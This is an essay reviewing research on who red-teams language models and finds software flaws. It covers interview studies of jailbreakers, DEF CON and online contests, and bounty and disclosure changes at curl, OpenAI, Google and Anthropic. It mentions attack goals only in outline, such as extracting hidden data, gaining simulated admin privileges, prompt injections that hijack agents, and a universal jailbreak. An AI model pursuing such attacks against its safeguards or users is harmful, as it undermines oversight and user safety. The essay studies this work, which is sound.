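Most participants attacked models in their own time because they enjoyed it or were curious. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" one said. Many also worried about what the models might do, including one who wanted the public to see that developers didn't have them under control. A few had professional reasons. One hoped somebody would hire him to do it, and another thought he had to understand the new models to keep working in his field. Recognition mattered too, and one participant recalled a post that about 100,000 people had seen. Pay and credit may have influenced who stayed, but they don't explain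 why most of these people started.

### Learning from one another in public

The participants learned largely by copying one another's prompts, changing them and posting the results. One thought the active group on Twitter was a dozen people at most, who traded ideas in group chats like improvised comedians. Participants were careful about credit, and one insisted that he had only collected and annotated other people's examples. Such collections were useful because most of the community's knowledge was in scattered screenshots, and most participants kept no organised records.

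Professional red teamers used the same posts. One said a company team had begun with an academic framework for attacking machine-learning models, then had to start again when the model's output was text instead of a number. The team built its new tools from what people were doing on Twitter. Professionals from different employers also shared an invitation-only Slack channel that hobbyists could not use.

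In effect, these people practised full disclosure. Only one reported being criticised for it, by a reader who wished he hadn't publicised jailbreaks. Another gave a good reason for publishing prompt injections, which had no fix. He said developers needed to know about them because there were some applications they shouldn't build.

However, Inie and colleagues found their participants through public posts, and their definition of red teaming includes sharing the results. They would have had trouble finding someone who reported a jailbreak privately and said nothing online. Their study is good evidence that public posts taught people to attack models, but it can't show what share of the people who found jailbreaks posted about them publicly.

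### What companies knew about attacks

People who built machine-learning products often had limited knowledge of attacks on them. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed staff at 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* and found that 25 lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022) interviewed 15 practitioners for *Industrial Practitioners' Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* and found that many confused attacks on models with ordinary security problems.

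Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 data scientists and data engineers for *"Security is not my field, I'm a stats major"* and found that lack of knowledge was only part of the reason they hadn't defended their models. Their employers also gave them little training or encouragement and often preferred them to work on something else. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 139 practitioners, found that prior knowledge of machine-learning security affected how they perceived the threats.

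These studies questioned people who build models rather than people who attack them. The findings are still relevant to participation, because a company that doesn't know about a kind of attack is unlikely to pay anyone to look for it. The results can't be compared directly with those of the later interviews described below, which include only people already involved in red teaming and so don't show whether awareness has risen among everyone else.

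### When red teaming becomes a job

In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) studied red teamers in China. They conducted two pilot interviews to improve their questions, then 15 main interviews. The 17 participants worked for technology companies, outsourcing firms, universities and government projects. Their average age was 26, and more than half had done red teaming for less than a year.

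Inside an organisation, a red team usually works against a "blue team", the staff who defend the system. In these accounts, the blue team tended to be larger and more senior. On one government project, six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Eleven participants said red teaming began only after developers had built the software, and four said it began just before release. A serious finding that late can delay the launch.

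Some managers discouraged red teams from succeeding. An outsourced red teamer said that on the fifth day of an exercise his boss hinted that the blue team should win. Another described finding a way to pause the sensors that supplied an AI weather forecasting system. The defenders couldn't repair the flaw, and angry managers ordered the red team to stop attacking.

A third-party researcher could respond to such an order by setting a deadline and then publishing, but employees and contractors normally can't. University researchers had more freedom. Two told Ren and colleagues that they took their findings directly to regulators, whereas people in industry generally tried to avoid regulators' attention. An engineer at an e-commerce company said that her employer aimed to be the second least compliant firm in its industry because it expected regulators to punish only the worst.

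Much of the work was also narrow. A red teamer at a social media company was responsible for a quarter of a list of banned keywords. An outside expert testing a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, which government agencies had helped compile, and wrote prompts to see whether the model would repeat the terms. Testing against that list is closer to content moderation than to most AI security research.

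The same expert said that his manager told the team not to reuse attacks already documented online, because the engineers would have fixed them. This is a small but direct example of publication changing what professional red teamers do. Avoiding known attacks could be a sensible way to find new flaws, but if the engineers had not fixed the published ones, nobody on the red team would notice.

The red teamers in China had less choice about what to test than the hobbyists of 2022, and enjoyed it less. The two studies differ in country, date and recruitment, so this doesn't prove that people lose their freedom when the work becomes a job. But several people in different organisations described pressure from managers, so their accounts are unlikely to reflect one bad employer.

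### How researchers choose what to look for

Most academic red teamers can choose their own targets, but the datasets and measures they inherit influence the choice. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who create or reuse red-teaming datasets, collections of prompts or conversations for testing whether a model gives harmful answers. Fifteen were PhD students, and the others included an undergraduate in India and a high-school student in China. All had a computer science background.

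Many of the practitioners were new to red teaming. Six had worked on it for about two years, seven for one year, and many of the others for only a few months. Several became interested after seeing people post jailbreaks online. Others wanted to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act or to try a technique from another field, and one started by entering a competition.

Twenty of the 22 treated red teaming as a search problem. The number of possible prompts is practically unlimited, so they wanted an efficient way to find many different prompts that work. They typically measured the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce forbidden output. The other two treated it as a classification problem, in which researchers first define harmful content and then measure how accurately a system detects it.

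Alvarado Garcia and colleagues attribute the difference in participants' approaches to training. They associate search with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and classification with language processing. Their data only partly fit this explanation. Fourteen participants described their expertise as language models or language processing, but only two used classification. The kind of work that machine-learning conferences reward could matter as much as training. One participant disliked work on rewriting prompts because he thought it contributed little to the technology.

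The search approach favours attacks that are easy to count. Nineteen participants tested single requests and only three tested longer conversations, although several believed that conversations reveal failures that single requests miss. None had worked on red teaming with an expert from outside computer science. How dangerous a jailbreak is depends heavily on how accurate the answer is, but one participant pointed out that machines can't reliably judge some answers, such as instructions for making poison gas, and that a professional has to check their accuracy.

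People who reused datasets usually accepted the definitions of harm that came with them. Some had little choice, because few datasets existed when they began. Others picked a dataset that earlier papers had used so they could compare their results fairly. One participant found that a popular dataset listed more than 100 harmful actions, but that many were the same action in different words.

These accounts show how newcomers' early work can resemble published attacks, but they don't show how common this is. Ten of the 22 participants reused existing datasets, but Alvarado Garcia and colleagues had deliberately invited similar numbers of people who created datasets and people who reused them, so this figure doesn't show how common reuse is among practitioners.

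### Experts, contractors and crowdworkers

Companies also bring in outsiders. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, reports on 26 interviews and three public red-teaming events. The quoted interviews that have dates took place in the second half of 2023. The research institute Data & Society produced the report jointly with the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, which maintains a public database of AI flaws. The alliance was partly studying its own work, because it had been a partner in one of the events, at the hacking conference DEF CON.

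Interviewees distinguished three kinds of expertise. A red teamer may know how AI systems are built, know a field such as medicine, or know from personal experience what a particular community would find offensive or false. Interviewees disagreed about which kind companies should look for. One complained that developers and their contractors were recruiting people "off the street" who had no training in testing. Another, who audits algorithms, thought that experts like herself were less representative of chatbot users.

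Both complaints are reasonable because they concern different flaws. Stealing data from a model takes technical skill, and so does preventing the theft. But someone with that skill may not notice when a model gives bad medical advice or insults people from an unfamiliar region. These failures often occur without an adversary, so the need for experts in culture or medicine is partly a need for testing that goes beyond security.

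Some outside experts didn't seek the work. A researcher and artist who studies online gender-based violence said people from civil society often end up being asked to test AI systems. An academic who had worked under contract for several companies thought each job made her better at the next. She had a salary from elsewhere, but noted that for people who depended on the work, it was temporary and came without employment benefits.

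Crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for a fee, are cheaper and easier to recruit. Singh and colleagues cite Anthropic's experience that some crowdworkers finished faster by reusing one template and changing a word or two each time. An industry practitioner said people wanted to hurry up and get paid. Another called the difference in pay between countries a human rights issue. Singh and colleagues give no pay rates for red teaming itself, but they cite a 2023 *TIME* article about Kenyan workers who earned around $2 an hour labelling data to make ChatGPT safer.

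Companies rarely told even paid outside red teamers what they had done about a finding, and one participant couldn't tell whether his work had changed anything. Rich Barton-Cooper had the same problem when he reported a jailbreak to xAI without a contract.

### Gender, country and language

Twenty-four of the 28 people interviewed by Inie and colleagues were men. The researchers approached 12 people who were not men, and four agreed to take part. Earlier studies found that women were less interested in tinkering with technology, and the researchers suggest this may be why fewer women were involved, but they leave the question for future research.

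Their figures aren't enough to test that idea because they don't include the number of men who refused. A woman who turns down an interview may still be attacking models, and women who posted rarely or under a pseudonym would have been harder to find.

Only two of the 17 participants in China were women. One of them, the e-commerce engineer, said that men had originally checked AI-generated pornography at her company. Some were uncomfortable and moved to other work or left, including a colleague who told her the work had affected his sex life. Managers began assigning the task to women, whom they considered more "stable" and less likely to quit.

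Ren and colleagues conclude that red teaming falls disproportionately on women, students and recent graduates. The evidence about students and recent graduates comes from several organisations, but the evidence about women comes mainly from this engineer. Women could be rare in the field and still do most of its worst work, as she describes. Companies' staffing records would show whether that is common.

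*Vulnerability Discovery for All* (Fulton, Katcher and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 16 people from marginalised groups who looked for vulnerabilities in ordinary software. They faced some obstacles that others did not, and being marginalised made some of the usual ones worse. The same may be true in AI security, but a beginner can attack a chatbot without first learning to program, so the obstacles to starting may be different.

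The places represented in these studies depend on where researchers look for participants. Inie and colleagues started from social media, and the universities they name are in North America, Ireland and Israel. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues started from dataset and code repositories, and their 22 participants lived in eight countries. Eleven were in Asia, nine in the United States, two in Europe, and none in Africa or Latin America. Like the many published papers from Asian institutions, this suggests that people who study the English-speaking jailbreak community miss much of the research.

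Where people come from can affect which flaws they find. A participant in China asked a model the same health question in English and Chinese and got answers that were harmful in different ways. A foreign researcher in South Korea struggled to decide whether prompts about cannabis were harmful, because the law there differed from the law at home. A team in Israel collected examples of social stigma, then kept only those that seemed reasonable to its members and to people living in the United States. At DEF CON, a community-college student asked a model about the small Indian town she came from and got a vague, general reply.

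### Contracts, distress and legal risk

NDAs can keep a flaw from the developer as well as the public. Contract red teamers told Singh and colleagues that they often decided not to raise a safety issue with the company that had hired them, because they feared that writing or speaking about it later would then break their NDA. A developer that wants to learn about flaws first may therefore learn about fewer of them because of its own contract.

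These accounts are direct evidence that NDAs change what people report, though nobody counted how often it happened. They don't show that NDAs stop people from taking part, because everyone who described the problem had signed one. Practitioners also saw confidentiality as a condition for getting paid and for testing unfinished models. Without NDAs, some of them might have had more freedom to publish but less access.

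There is some evidence that distressing material leads people to quit. The clearest case is the man who resigned from the e-commerce company, although his colleague told the story. Most companies in China offered their red teamers no formal psychological support, and one participant said staff had to take responsibility for their own mental health. People who checked or labelled images and videos seemed to suffer most. The maker of an AI therapy product did arrange counselling, but for distressed users who were helping to test it.

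The evidence on legal risk is weaker. Singh and colleagues warn of account bans and lawsuits, but they base this on the 2024 safe-harbour proposal, not on their own interviews. The people Inie and colleagues interviewed were not very afraid. The researchers asked them to share their screens and attack a model during a recorded call. Anyone seriously worried about being banned or sued would probably have declined, so the confidence of those who accepted is weak evidence about legal fear in general.

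### Who agrees to be interviewed

| Study | People interviewed | How the researchers found them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inie and colleagues | 28 people who attacked language models | Prominent posters online, then their suggestions |
| Singh and colleagues | Practitioners and participants in public events, in 26 interviews | Interviews alongside observation of three events |
| Ren and colleagues | 17 people in China, including two early interviews | Social and professional networks, then participants' contacts |
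| Alvarado Garcia and colleagues | 22 people who created or reused datasets | Public dataset and code repositories |

Researchers who ask each participant to suggest another tend to recruit people who already know each other. Someone who works alone, or who knows only colleagues bound by the same NDA, is unlikely to be suggested. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues avoided part of this problem by listing 107 qualified people and inviting 76 of them. But they ranked the list by downloads, citations and similar signs of popularity, and started at the top. They also excluded work on security exploits and code generation, which removed many of the people most likely to know the disclosure norms of software security.

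The response rates suggest that people from industry are also underrepresented. Three of the 16 invited from industry took part (19 per cent), compared with 19 of the other 60 (32 per cent). The numbers are too small to establish a real difference, and people may have declined because they were busy. Still, company red teamers often work with confidential systems, so they would have more reason than most academics to avoid an interview about their work.

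Small samples can miss fairly common experiences. If one practitioner in eight had given up a project because of a legal threat, a random sample of 22 would include none of these practitioners about 5 per cent of the time. These samples weren't random, and people who have given up are much harder to reach than people who are still posting, so the real chance of missing them is higher. Interviewers looking for the range of experiences can reasonably accept this risk. Inie and colleagues mostly avoid counting how many participants held a view, because they wanted to describe the activity and develop a theory of it, not to estimate how common each view was.

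The four studies also did not follow their interviewees over several years. Some of the 28 people interviewed about jailbreaking ChatGPT in its first weeks hoped to be hired, and others just wanted to play. Interviewing them again would show how many got jobs, how many of those hired can still publish what they find, and how many stopped jailbreaking because it was no longer fun.

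## Evidence from competitions and bug bounty programmes

Organisers of competitions and bug bounties record every entry, so they can count people whom an interviewer would never have found. They also change their rules on known dates, so researchers can see what participants did next. Their records omit people who thought of entering but didn't.

### Two contests at DEF CON

In August 2023, visitors to the DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas could try to make chatbots misbehave in the Generative Red Team Challenge. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* reports that 2,244 people tested models from eight developers over two and a half days. Participants shared 156 laptops, and each had 50 minutes to complete as many of 21 challenges as they could. Participants and models exchanged 164,208 messages.

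The organisers tried to bring in people who don't usually attend hacking conferences. SeedAI, a non-profit that helped run the event, flew in 220 students from 18 states, about a tenth of all participants. Black Tech Street led more than 60 residents of Greenwood, a historically Black district of Tulsa, there. The cost of reaching Las Vegas may well have been a bigger obstacle than lack of skill.

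Successes were spread widely. According to their slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, the organisers accepted 2,702 of 6,384 submissions, an average of 1.2 accepted submissions per participant. The three winners had 58 accepted submissions between them, about 2 per cent of the total. Cody Ho, a Stanford student specialising in AI, came first. Alex Gray, who also knew something about generative AI beforehand, came second, and an entrant from Seattle named Kumar came third. Nobody could get very far ahead because many challenges were easy and participants had only 50 minutes.

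Much of the work was outside AI security. Only 29 per cent of the conversations were on the four challenges closest to it, in which participants tried to extract a hidden credit card number, persuade a simulated administrator to give them privileges, or carry out a prompt injection. In the other challenges, they looked for problems such as arithmetic errors, stereotypes and false historical claims.

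Some participants may have come back for another turn. The slides give an average of 3.82 conversations per user, but 17,469 conversations among 2,244 people is 7.8 each. The smaller figure would make sense if it were an average per turn at a laptop and people took about two turns each. That would mean roughly 4,600 turns, which would have kept the laptops busy for 24 hours and was possible in the time available. This is a guess, though, and returning the same weekend doesn't show that people went on to take up AI security research.

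The 2024 contest was harder. Participants had to document flaws in a single model instead of collecting bad answers from several, according to CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University. A flaw was behaviour that significantly violated the model card, the document in which a developer sets out what a model can do and how its safeguards should work. Participants had to show that their inputs were likely to produce bad output, not just that they had done so once, and judges read every report.

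Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at the centre, won the prize for best single submission and described the experience for CSET. He earned his first bounty with a jailbreak, after the judges advised him on how to improve the report. He then showed that the model gave false legal advice and described laws that didn't exist. The judges liked this but told him he needed 20 prompts rather than eight. After he supplied them, the model card gained a warning that the model may accidentally give professional advice.

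His account shows beginners and experts what a good report requires. It ends with the developer making a change, and few of the outside testers interviewed ever heard of such a change. But he was already a professional researcher, and he credits much of his success to knowing what language models can do and where their mistakes could hurt people. CSET doesn't say how many people entered, so we can't tell how many the higher standard put off.

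On the second day the organisers also required submissions in English, because the judges had struggled to grade samples in Japanese and Korean. This requirement ruled out the kind of flaw that English-speaking developers are most likely to miss.

### Online contests

People can enter an online contest without travelling. HackAPrompt, which Sander Schulhoff and colleagues describe in *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023), drew about 2,800 people from more than 50 countries in the spring of 2023. They submitted over 600,000 prompts designed to make three models disobey their instructions, or more than 200 per entrant. Entrants at DEF CON sent fewer than 40 each, if half the messages were the models' replies. HackAPrompt lasted weeks, so people who enjoyed it could keep going.

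Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs online contests with cash prizes, called arenas. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by Andy Zou and colleagues, describes one in which entrants attacked 22 AI agents. They made 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 60,000 (about 3 per cent) succeeded. These totals are useful for studying the agents but are a poor measure of participation, since one persistent entrant can make thousands of attempts.

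In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to try to get past the classifiers protecting one of its models, over eight levels of questions about chemical weapons. Of 339 participants, four passed every level, one of them with a universal jailbreak. A contest can make AI security look like a mass activity or a specialist one, depending largely on how hard a task the organisers set.

### A few people find most of the bugs

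A bounty that has run for years can show who continued the work, whereas even a complete list of contest entrants can't. One of the best-documented bounties is for curl, an open-source data transfer program that runs on billions of devices. Its flaws are ordinary bugs in code, but its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, publishes unusually full figures.

In the programme's first five and a half years, according to Stenberg, in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, curl received 477 reports and paid for 69 of them. The payments went to 27 people:

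| Finders | Rewarded reports | Share of all rewarded reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harry Sintonen | 25 | 36% |
| The next four | 19 | 28% |
| The other 22 | 25 | 36% |

The top three finders at curl made 54 per cent of the rewarded reports, whereas the top three at DEF CON made 2 per cent of the accepted submissions. If Sintonen had lost interest in the first year, curl would have missed many more vulnerabilities than if any one of the 22 occasional finders had. A rule that keeps a few experienced people may therefore improve security more than one that attracts hundreds of beginners, although the experienced people were once beginners themselves.

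AI security may be less concentrated than this. Stenberg says that curl's best bug finders understand its code, its design and the protocols it uses, which takes years to learn. A jailbreak usually requires less background. But the Anthropic contest suggests that once developers have dealt with the easy jailbreaks, the remaining ones may also be found by only a small group.

### curl stops paying

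curl's bounty worked well for most of its life. It paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, and over 15 per cent of reports described real flaws. In 2025 that share fell below 5 per cent as people sent in long, plausible reports that AI systems had written about imaginary flaws. Three or four members of the security team each spent at least half an hour on every report, so finding one real vulnerability among 20 reports took them 30 hours or more in total. Some of these volunteers had only three hours a week for curl.

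Stenberg tried other remedies first. According to the Linux news site LWN, he told an audience that he had asked people submitting bug reports to declare whether they had used AI. Three or four said they had before people stopped admitting it. People he banned could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming worked slightly better, but not well enough.

He ended the bounty on 31 January 2026. Curl's published policy is now never to offer rewards for reported vulnerabilities, though some of the press called the change a suspension.

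Reports fell at first. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026*, thought it was too early to draw conclusions, partly because he had stopped paying for reports and moved reporting from HackerOne to the code-hosting site GitHub at the same time. GitHub lacked features his team needed, such as a way to publish invalid reports. Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*, explains that curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without paying.

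The number of reports then rose to a little over twice the 2025 rate, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*. Most reporters used AI, but the quality of the reports was now high. Stenberg (2026) later indicated that more than 11 per cent of the year's reports had been real vulnerabilities. In mid-2025 curl was getting about two reports a week, so about one real vulnerability every ten weeks. Twice as many reports at 11 per cent would give one roughly every two weeks.

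So curl didn't need to pay to get many useful reports. This doesn't show that pay made no difference, because the tools changed during the same months. More than 20 other open-source projects told Stenberg they were also receiving more reports of decent quality. He called this poll "totally unscientific", but it makes better AI tools a more likely explanation for the rise than anything curl did.

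Pay also doesn't fully explain the earlier flood of reports. HackerOne compared curl with other open-source projects that offered bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails, and found that their report numbers stayed flat or fell slightly while curl's rose sharply. Stenberg still suspects that money was a large part of the cause, and he may be right, but something else must have drawn people to curl in particular.

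Stenberg expected his best reporters to stay without pay but accepted that some skilled professionals might leave. The totals can't show whether he was right, but a project that credits finders by name could check by comparing the names credited before and after payment ended.

### When good reports are too many

The curl maintainers still had too much work after the quality of reports improved, because a real vulnerability takes more work than an obvious fake. Exhausted, they stopped accepting vulnerability reports in July 2026, except from companies with paid support contracts. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* and other posts on his blog, describes the month as a great relief. No company signed up for a contract to get this exception, so he concluded that commercial users weren't worried.

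By early August he knew of no harm from the pause, but acknowledged that it was too soon to be sure. The reports soon resumed. The October release fixed 22 vulnerabilities, one of which was only the third that curl had rated high in severity since 2021. A salaried Anthropic employee, rather than a bounty hunter, had found this flaw, the most serious of the period, with the company's AI scanner.

Since 26 October 2026, curl has required finders to report flaws of low or medium severity publicly on GitHub, before a fix exists. Only serious flaws stay private. Stenberg, in *Scrutinize our assessments*, says that over 90 per cent of recent submissions fell below the high-severity threshold, so curl now asks for something close to full disclosure for most reports.

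This reverses the argument of the 1990s, when finders wanted publicity and vendors resisted it. Stenberg hopes that outsiders will help assess reports and check the fixes. He admits that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit flaws, but considers this tolerable for flaws that are "not terrible". Newcomers should benefit from watching experienced people argue about whether a report is real. The public record should also reduce duplicates, since finders can check it before writing a report. But newcomers' mistakes will be public too, which may discourage some from trying.

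### OpenAI pays more

OpenAI's security bounty has a longer record of pay changes. eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* (2025) reports that the programme had rewarded 209 submissions in just under two years by March 2025. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities* reports that the company then raised its maximum reward from $20,000 to $100,000. A year later, Infosecurity Magazine put the total number of rewarded submissions at 409.

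OpenAI therefore rewarded about nine reports a month before the increase and 17 a month after it. The higher maximum may have helped, but few reports qualify for a maximum reward. In the same year, OpenAI also released more products, so finders had more code to attack, and they also had better tools.

In March 2026, OpenAI added a second bounty for safety problems that don't count as security vulnerabilities. It covers AI agents that take harmful actions, leaks of the company's proprietary information, ways around account restrictions, and prompt injections that hijack a user's agent at least half the time (OpenAI, 2026). The 50% threshold makes reports easy to check, but it excludes an attack that works once in 50 tries, which might still be very useful to an attacker who can try thousands of times.

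This programme gives people a financial reason to study agents, but it still excludes jailbreaks, so it does little for the hobbyists who first made jailbreaking popular.

OpenAI raised its security rewards again in November 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* says that for flaws of medium severity or worse, the middle of the pay range is now, on average, over four times as high as before. A critical flaw in a core product normally earns up to $30,000 before bonuses, and an exceptional one up to $100,000. A five-level loyalty scheme gives larger bonuses at higher levels, and good reports earn a further multiplier.

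OpenAI's loyalty scheme rewards continued work, which contests mostly don't. If it succeeds, the same few people may submit more reports, and the higher total could be mistaken for many new participants. Evaluators would therefore need to count first-time finders. They would also need to date reports by when they were submitted, because OpenAI is applying the new rates to unpaid reports it had already received, which higher pay can't have prompted.

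### Why Google and Anthropic want to publish sooner

When more people search with similar tools, more of them find the same flaws. *Expanding Transparency*, which Google announced in November 2026, says that the company's bounty programme receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023 and that the average report is three times as long.

That figure may reflect a larger number of reports as well as AI leading people to the same bugs. If people pick at random from a fixed pool of bugs, the number of duplicates grows roughly with the square of the number of reports. About four times as many reports would then produce about 15 times as many duplicates, even if nobody's methods had changed. Google's figure doesn't show how much each effect contributed.

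Bounty programmes generally pay only the first person to report a bug, so duplicate reports reduce what a finder can expect to earn. If the chance of being first falls from 90 to 50 per cent, a $10,000 reward is worth $5,000 on average instead of $9,000. Some of the recent increases in rewards may only compensate for this.

In response, Google will automatically publish reports that are submitted from 1 December 2026 onwards and earn $10,000 or more. It will publish them at least 30 days after the fix and seven days after notifying the finder of the reward. Finders can stay anonymous and propose edits. The rule excludes special events that may involve unreleased products. Google says it wants researchers and AI agents to learn from the reports. Its Chrome programme already publishes all reported vulnerabilities after a delay.

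Publishing bug bounty reports about flaws that have fixes carries fairly little risk. The educational benefit is less certain. A report that earned $10,000 shows excellent work, but a beginner might learn more from one that earned $500, or from a rejected one with an explanation. Human newcomers may also face more competition, because an AI agent can read all the published reports overnight.

Anthropic is shortening deadlines for vulnerabilities that people and AI systems at the company find in other organisations' software. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* compares the old policy with the new one:

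| Stage | Current policy | Reports from 1 January 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publication of a high or critical flaw | 90 days | 30 days |
| Publication of any other flaw | 90 days | 45 days |
| Escalation to an outside coordinator if the maintainer doesn't reply | 30 days | 15 days |
| Wait between a patch and full technical details | 45 days | 30 days |
| Publication of a flaw that attackers are already using | 7 days | 7 days |

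Anthropic gives rediscovery as its reason. It says the old deadlines assumed that people would fix bugs at human speed and were unlikely to find the same bug independently, and that "Neither assumption holds today." Its policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, allows 14 more days for a maintainer who is making progress, and other adjustments for unusually complex repairs.

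In May 2026 a contributor to a security mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026) described another way flaws might be rediscovered. Researchers and maintainers now discuss unpublished flaws with public AI services, and if the operators train new models on those conversations, a later user might find the same flaw more easily. The contributor asked whether shorter embargoes would help, but gave no example of a flaw being rediscovered this way.

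Faster rediscovery is a good reason to shorten a deadline, as the earlier calculation of attackers' exposure shows, but a short deadline is much less useful if maintainers can't meet it. According to its dashboard, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to open-source projects by 2 November. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 and patched 629, or 12 per cent of the total. Some reports were recent, so the final share will be higher. But Anthropic is also holding serious reports that are more than 90 days old, which it plans to publish after a further 30 days.

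Human review limits Anthropic too. Its models had produced 37,966 candidate findings, but outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376, of which they judged 94 per cent valid. Maintainers can be stricter. When Anthropic's Mythos model reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl, Stenberg's team accepted one, called another an ordinary bug, and rejected three because curl's documentation already described the behaviour. Five findings are too few to contradict the firms' figure, but they show that much work can remain after someone declares a finding valid.

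### Why software rules matter to AI security researchers

Most of these changes concern flaws that AI finds in ordinary software, not jailbreaks or other flaws in a model. They still affect people who study AI systems, because many of the same people search for both kinds of flaw, often through the same platforms. When OpenAI pays four times as much for a bug in ChatGPT's code and nothing for most jailbreaks, someone who can find either has a reason to look for bugs instead.

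The changes also affect who gets credit. If a researcher agrees to keep a flaw in an open-source AI tool private for 90 days and Anthropic's model finds it a week later, Anthropic may now publish first.

Finally, each report takes maintainers' time away from other reports. An overworked maintainer may miss a student's important finding when it is the 40th message of the week. Stenberg says that most of curl's reporters are first-timers unknown to the team, so they have no reputation to get their reports read sooner. Larger organisations can ease this problem by pacing their reports, as Anthropic says it does.

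### A government clearinghouse

In June 2026, President Trump ordered a US government clearinghouse to manage the large number of software flaws being reported, and the White House (2026) announced its launch in July under the name Gold Eagle. The Treasury, the Department of War and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, run it with companies that take part voluntarily. It is meant to stop organisations from scanning the same software repeatedly, check whether reported flaws are real, and decide which to patch first.

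Outside finders can reach Gold Eagle through VINCE, Carnegie Mellon's disclosure platform. Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* says anyone can report there, anonymously or by name if they want to take part in the discussions. This makes reporting easier than most company programmes do. A student with no contacts could use it, and merging duplicates might keep her from sending a maintainer a report he already has.

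Gold Eagle is meant to handle software vulnerabilities that people find with AI, and it doesn't replace existing disclosure programmes, according to Mondaq. It isn't the independent clearinghouse for jailbreaks that some researchers want. Mondaq also warned that the 2015 law protecting companies from some lawsuits over shared security information would expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it. That protection matters more to companies than to individual finders, but Gold Eagle depends on companies acting on what finders send.

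Cybersecurity Dive reported considerable scepticism about Gold Eagle among experts, but also the view that it could be valuable "if it is executed well". According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), the Linux Foundation and about 20 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, launched a similar industry effort called Akrites in June. It is a shared response team with a single disclosure process for important open-source projects. If it works, people who find vulnerabilities will have fewer procedures to learn.

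### What economists have measured

Economists have studied older changes in software security with enough data to say something about causes. Ashish Arora and colleagues found in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010) that once a flaw became public, the chance that its vendor would release a patch at any given moment rose nearly two and a half times. This supports the old claim that publicity makes vendors patch flaws faster.

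Publicity also affects attackers. In *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (2006), Arora, Anand Nandkumar and Rahul Telang found that when a vendor patched a previously secret flaw, attacks jumped and then declined. Attackers can learn from the patch where to look, and many users install patches late. When the flaw was already public, a patch reduced attacks.

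The first result should carry over to flaws in AI products that developers can repair, but not to jailbreaks that have no fix. It may also be weaker for volunteer maintainers. An embarrassed company can assign more engineers, but curl's maintainers responded to pressure by taking July off. The jump in attacks should be smaller for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, since attackers can't examine the patch and users don't have to install it.

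In *Hacking for Good* (2021), a study of programmes on HackerOne, Kiran Sridhar and Ming Ng estimated that a 10 per cent increase in rewards brings only 1 or 2 per cent more valid reports. If that held for OpenAI, a fourfold increase in rewards would bring between 15 and 32 per cent more. OpenAI's rewarded reports rose by nearly 90 per cent in the year after it raised rewards in 2025, so on this estimate something other than pay probably caused most of the rise. However, the estimate comes from ordinary differences in rewards and may not apply to such large changes.

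The evidence on pay from Google is more favourable. Google announced a fivefold rise in rewards in 2024, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI is upping its bug bounty rewards as security worries rise*. Serena Wang and colleagues, several of them from Google, examined that change in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025) and found that Google received more high-value bugs afterwards. Some came from experienced finders who had shifted to the better-paid flaws, and others from skilled researchers new to the programme.

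The two studies can both be right, because higher pay may have little effect on the total number of reports but still change who looks for flaws and which flaws they look for. That change matters more than the total for AI security, where companies now pay well for reports of some flaws and refuse reports of others.

Thomas Maillart and colleagues found in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2017) that finders tend to leave older programmes for newly opened ones, where the easy bugs are still available. A new AI bounty could therefore attract many finders quickly by drawing them from other companies' programmes, without adding anyone to the field.

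### Which results to expect, and when

Most of the 2026 changes are too recent for this kind of study:

| Change | Starts | Evidence so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| curl ends its bounty | 31 January 2026 | Reports fell, then rose to over twice the 2025 rate |
| OpenAI opens its safety bounty | 25 March 2026 | The count of 409 covers only the older security bounty |
| Gold Eagle | July 2026 | The White House says it has begun taking reports |
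| curl handles lesser flaws in public | 26 October 2026 | Too recent |
| OpenAI raises security rewards | November 2026 | Too recent |
| Google publishes its best-paid reports | Reports from 1 December 2026 | First publications due in early 2027 |
| Anthropic shortens its deadlines | Reports from 1 January 2027 | Not yet in force |

Report counts before and after each rule change will be hard to interpret, because AI tools are improving and several companies are changing their rules within a few weeks of one another. A finder who sends more reports in January might be responding to OpenAI's rewards, Google's published examples or a new model.

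Google's $10,000 threshold allows a better comparison because it creates two groups of reports that differ mainly in whether the public can read them. If publication teaches people, later reports should improve most for the kinds of flaw that Google has published. The flaws differ in other ways too, so researchers would want to compare reports close to the threshold. They would also have to check that Google didn't set some awards just below the threshold to keep those reports private.

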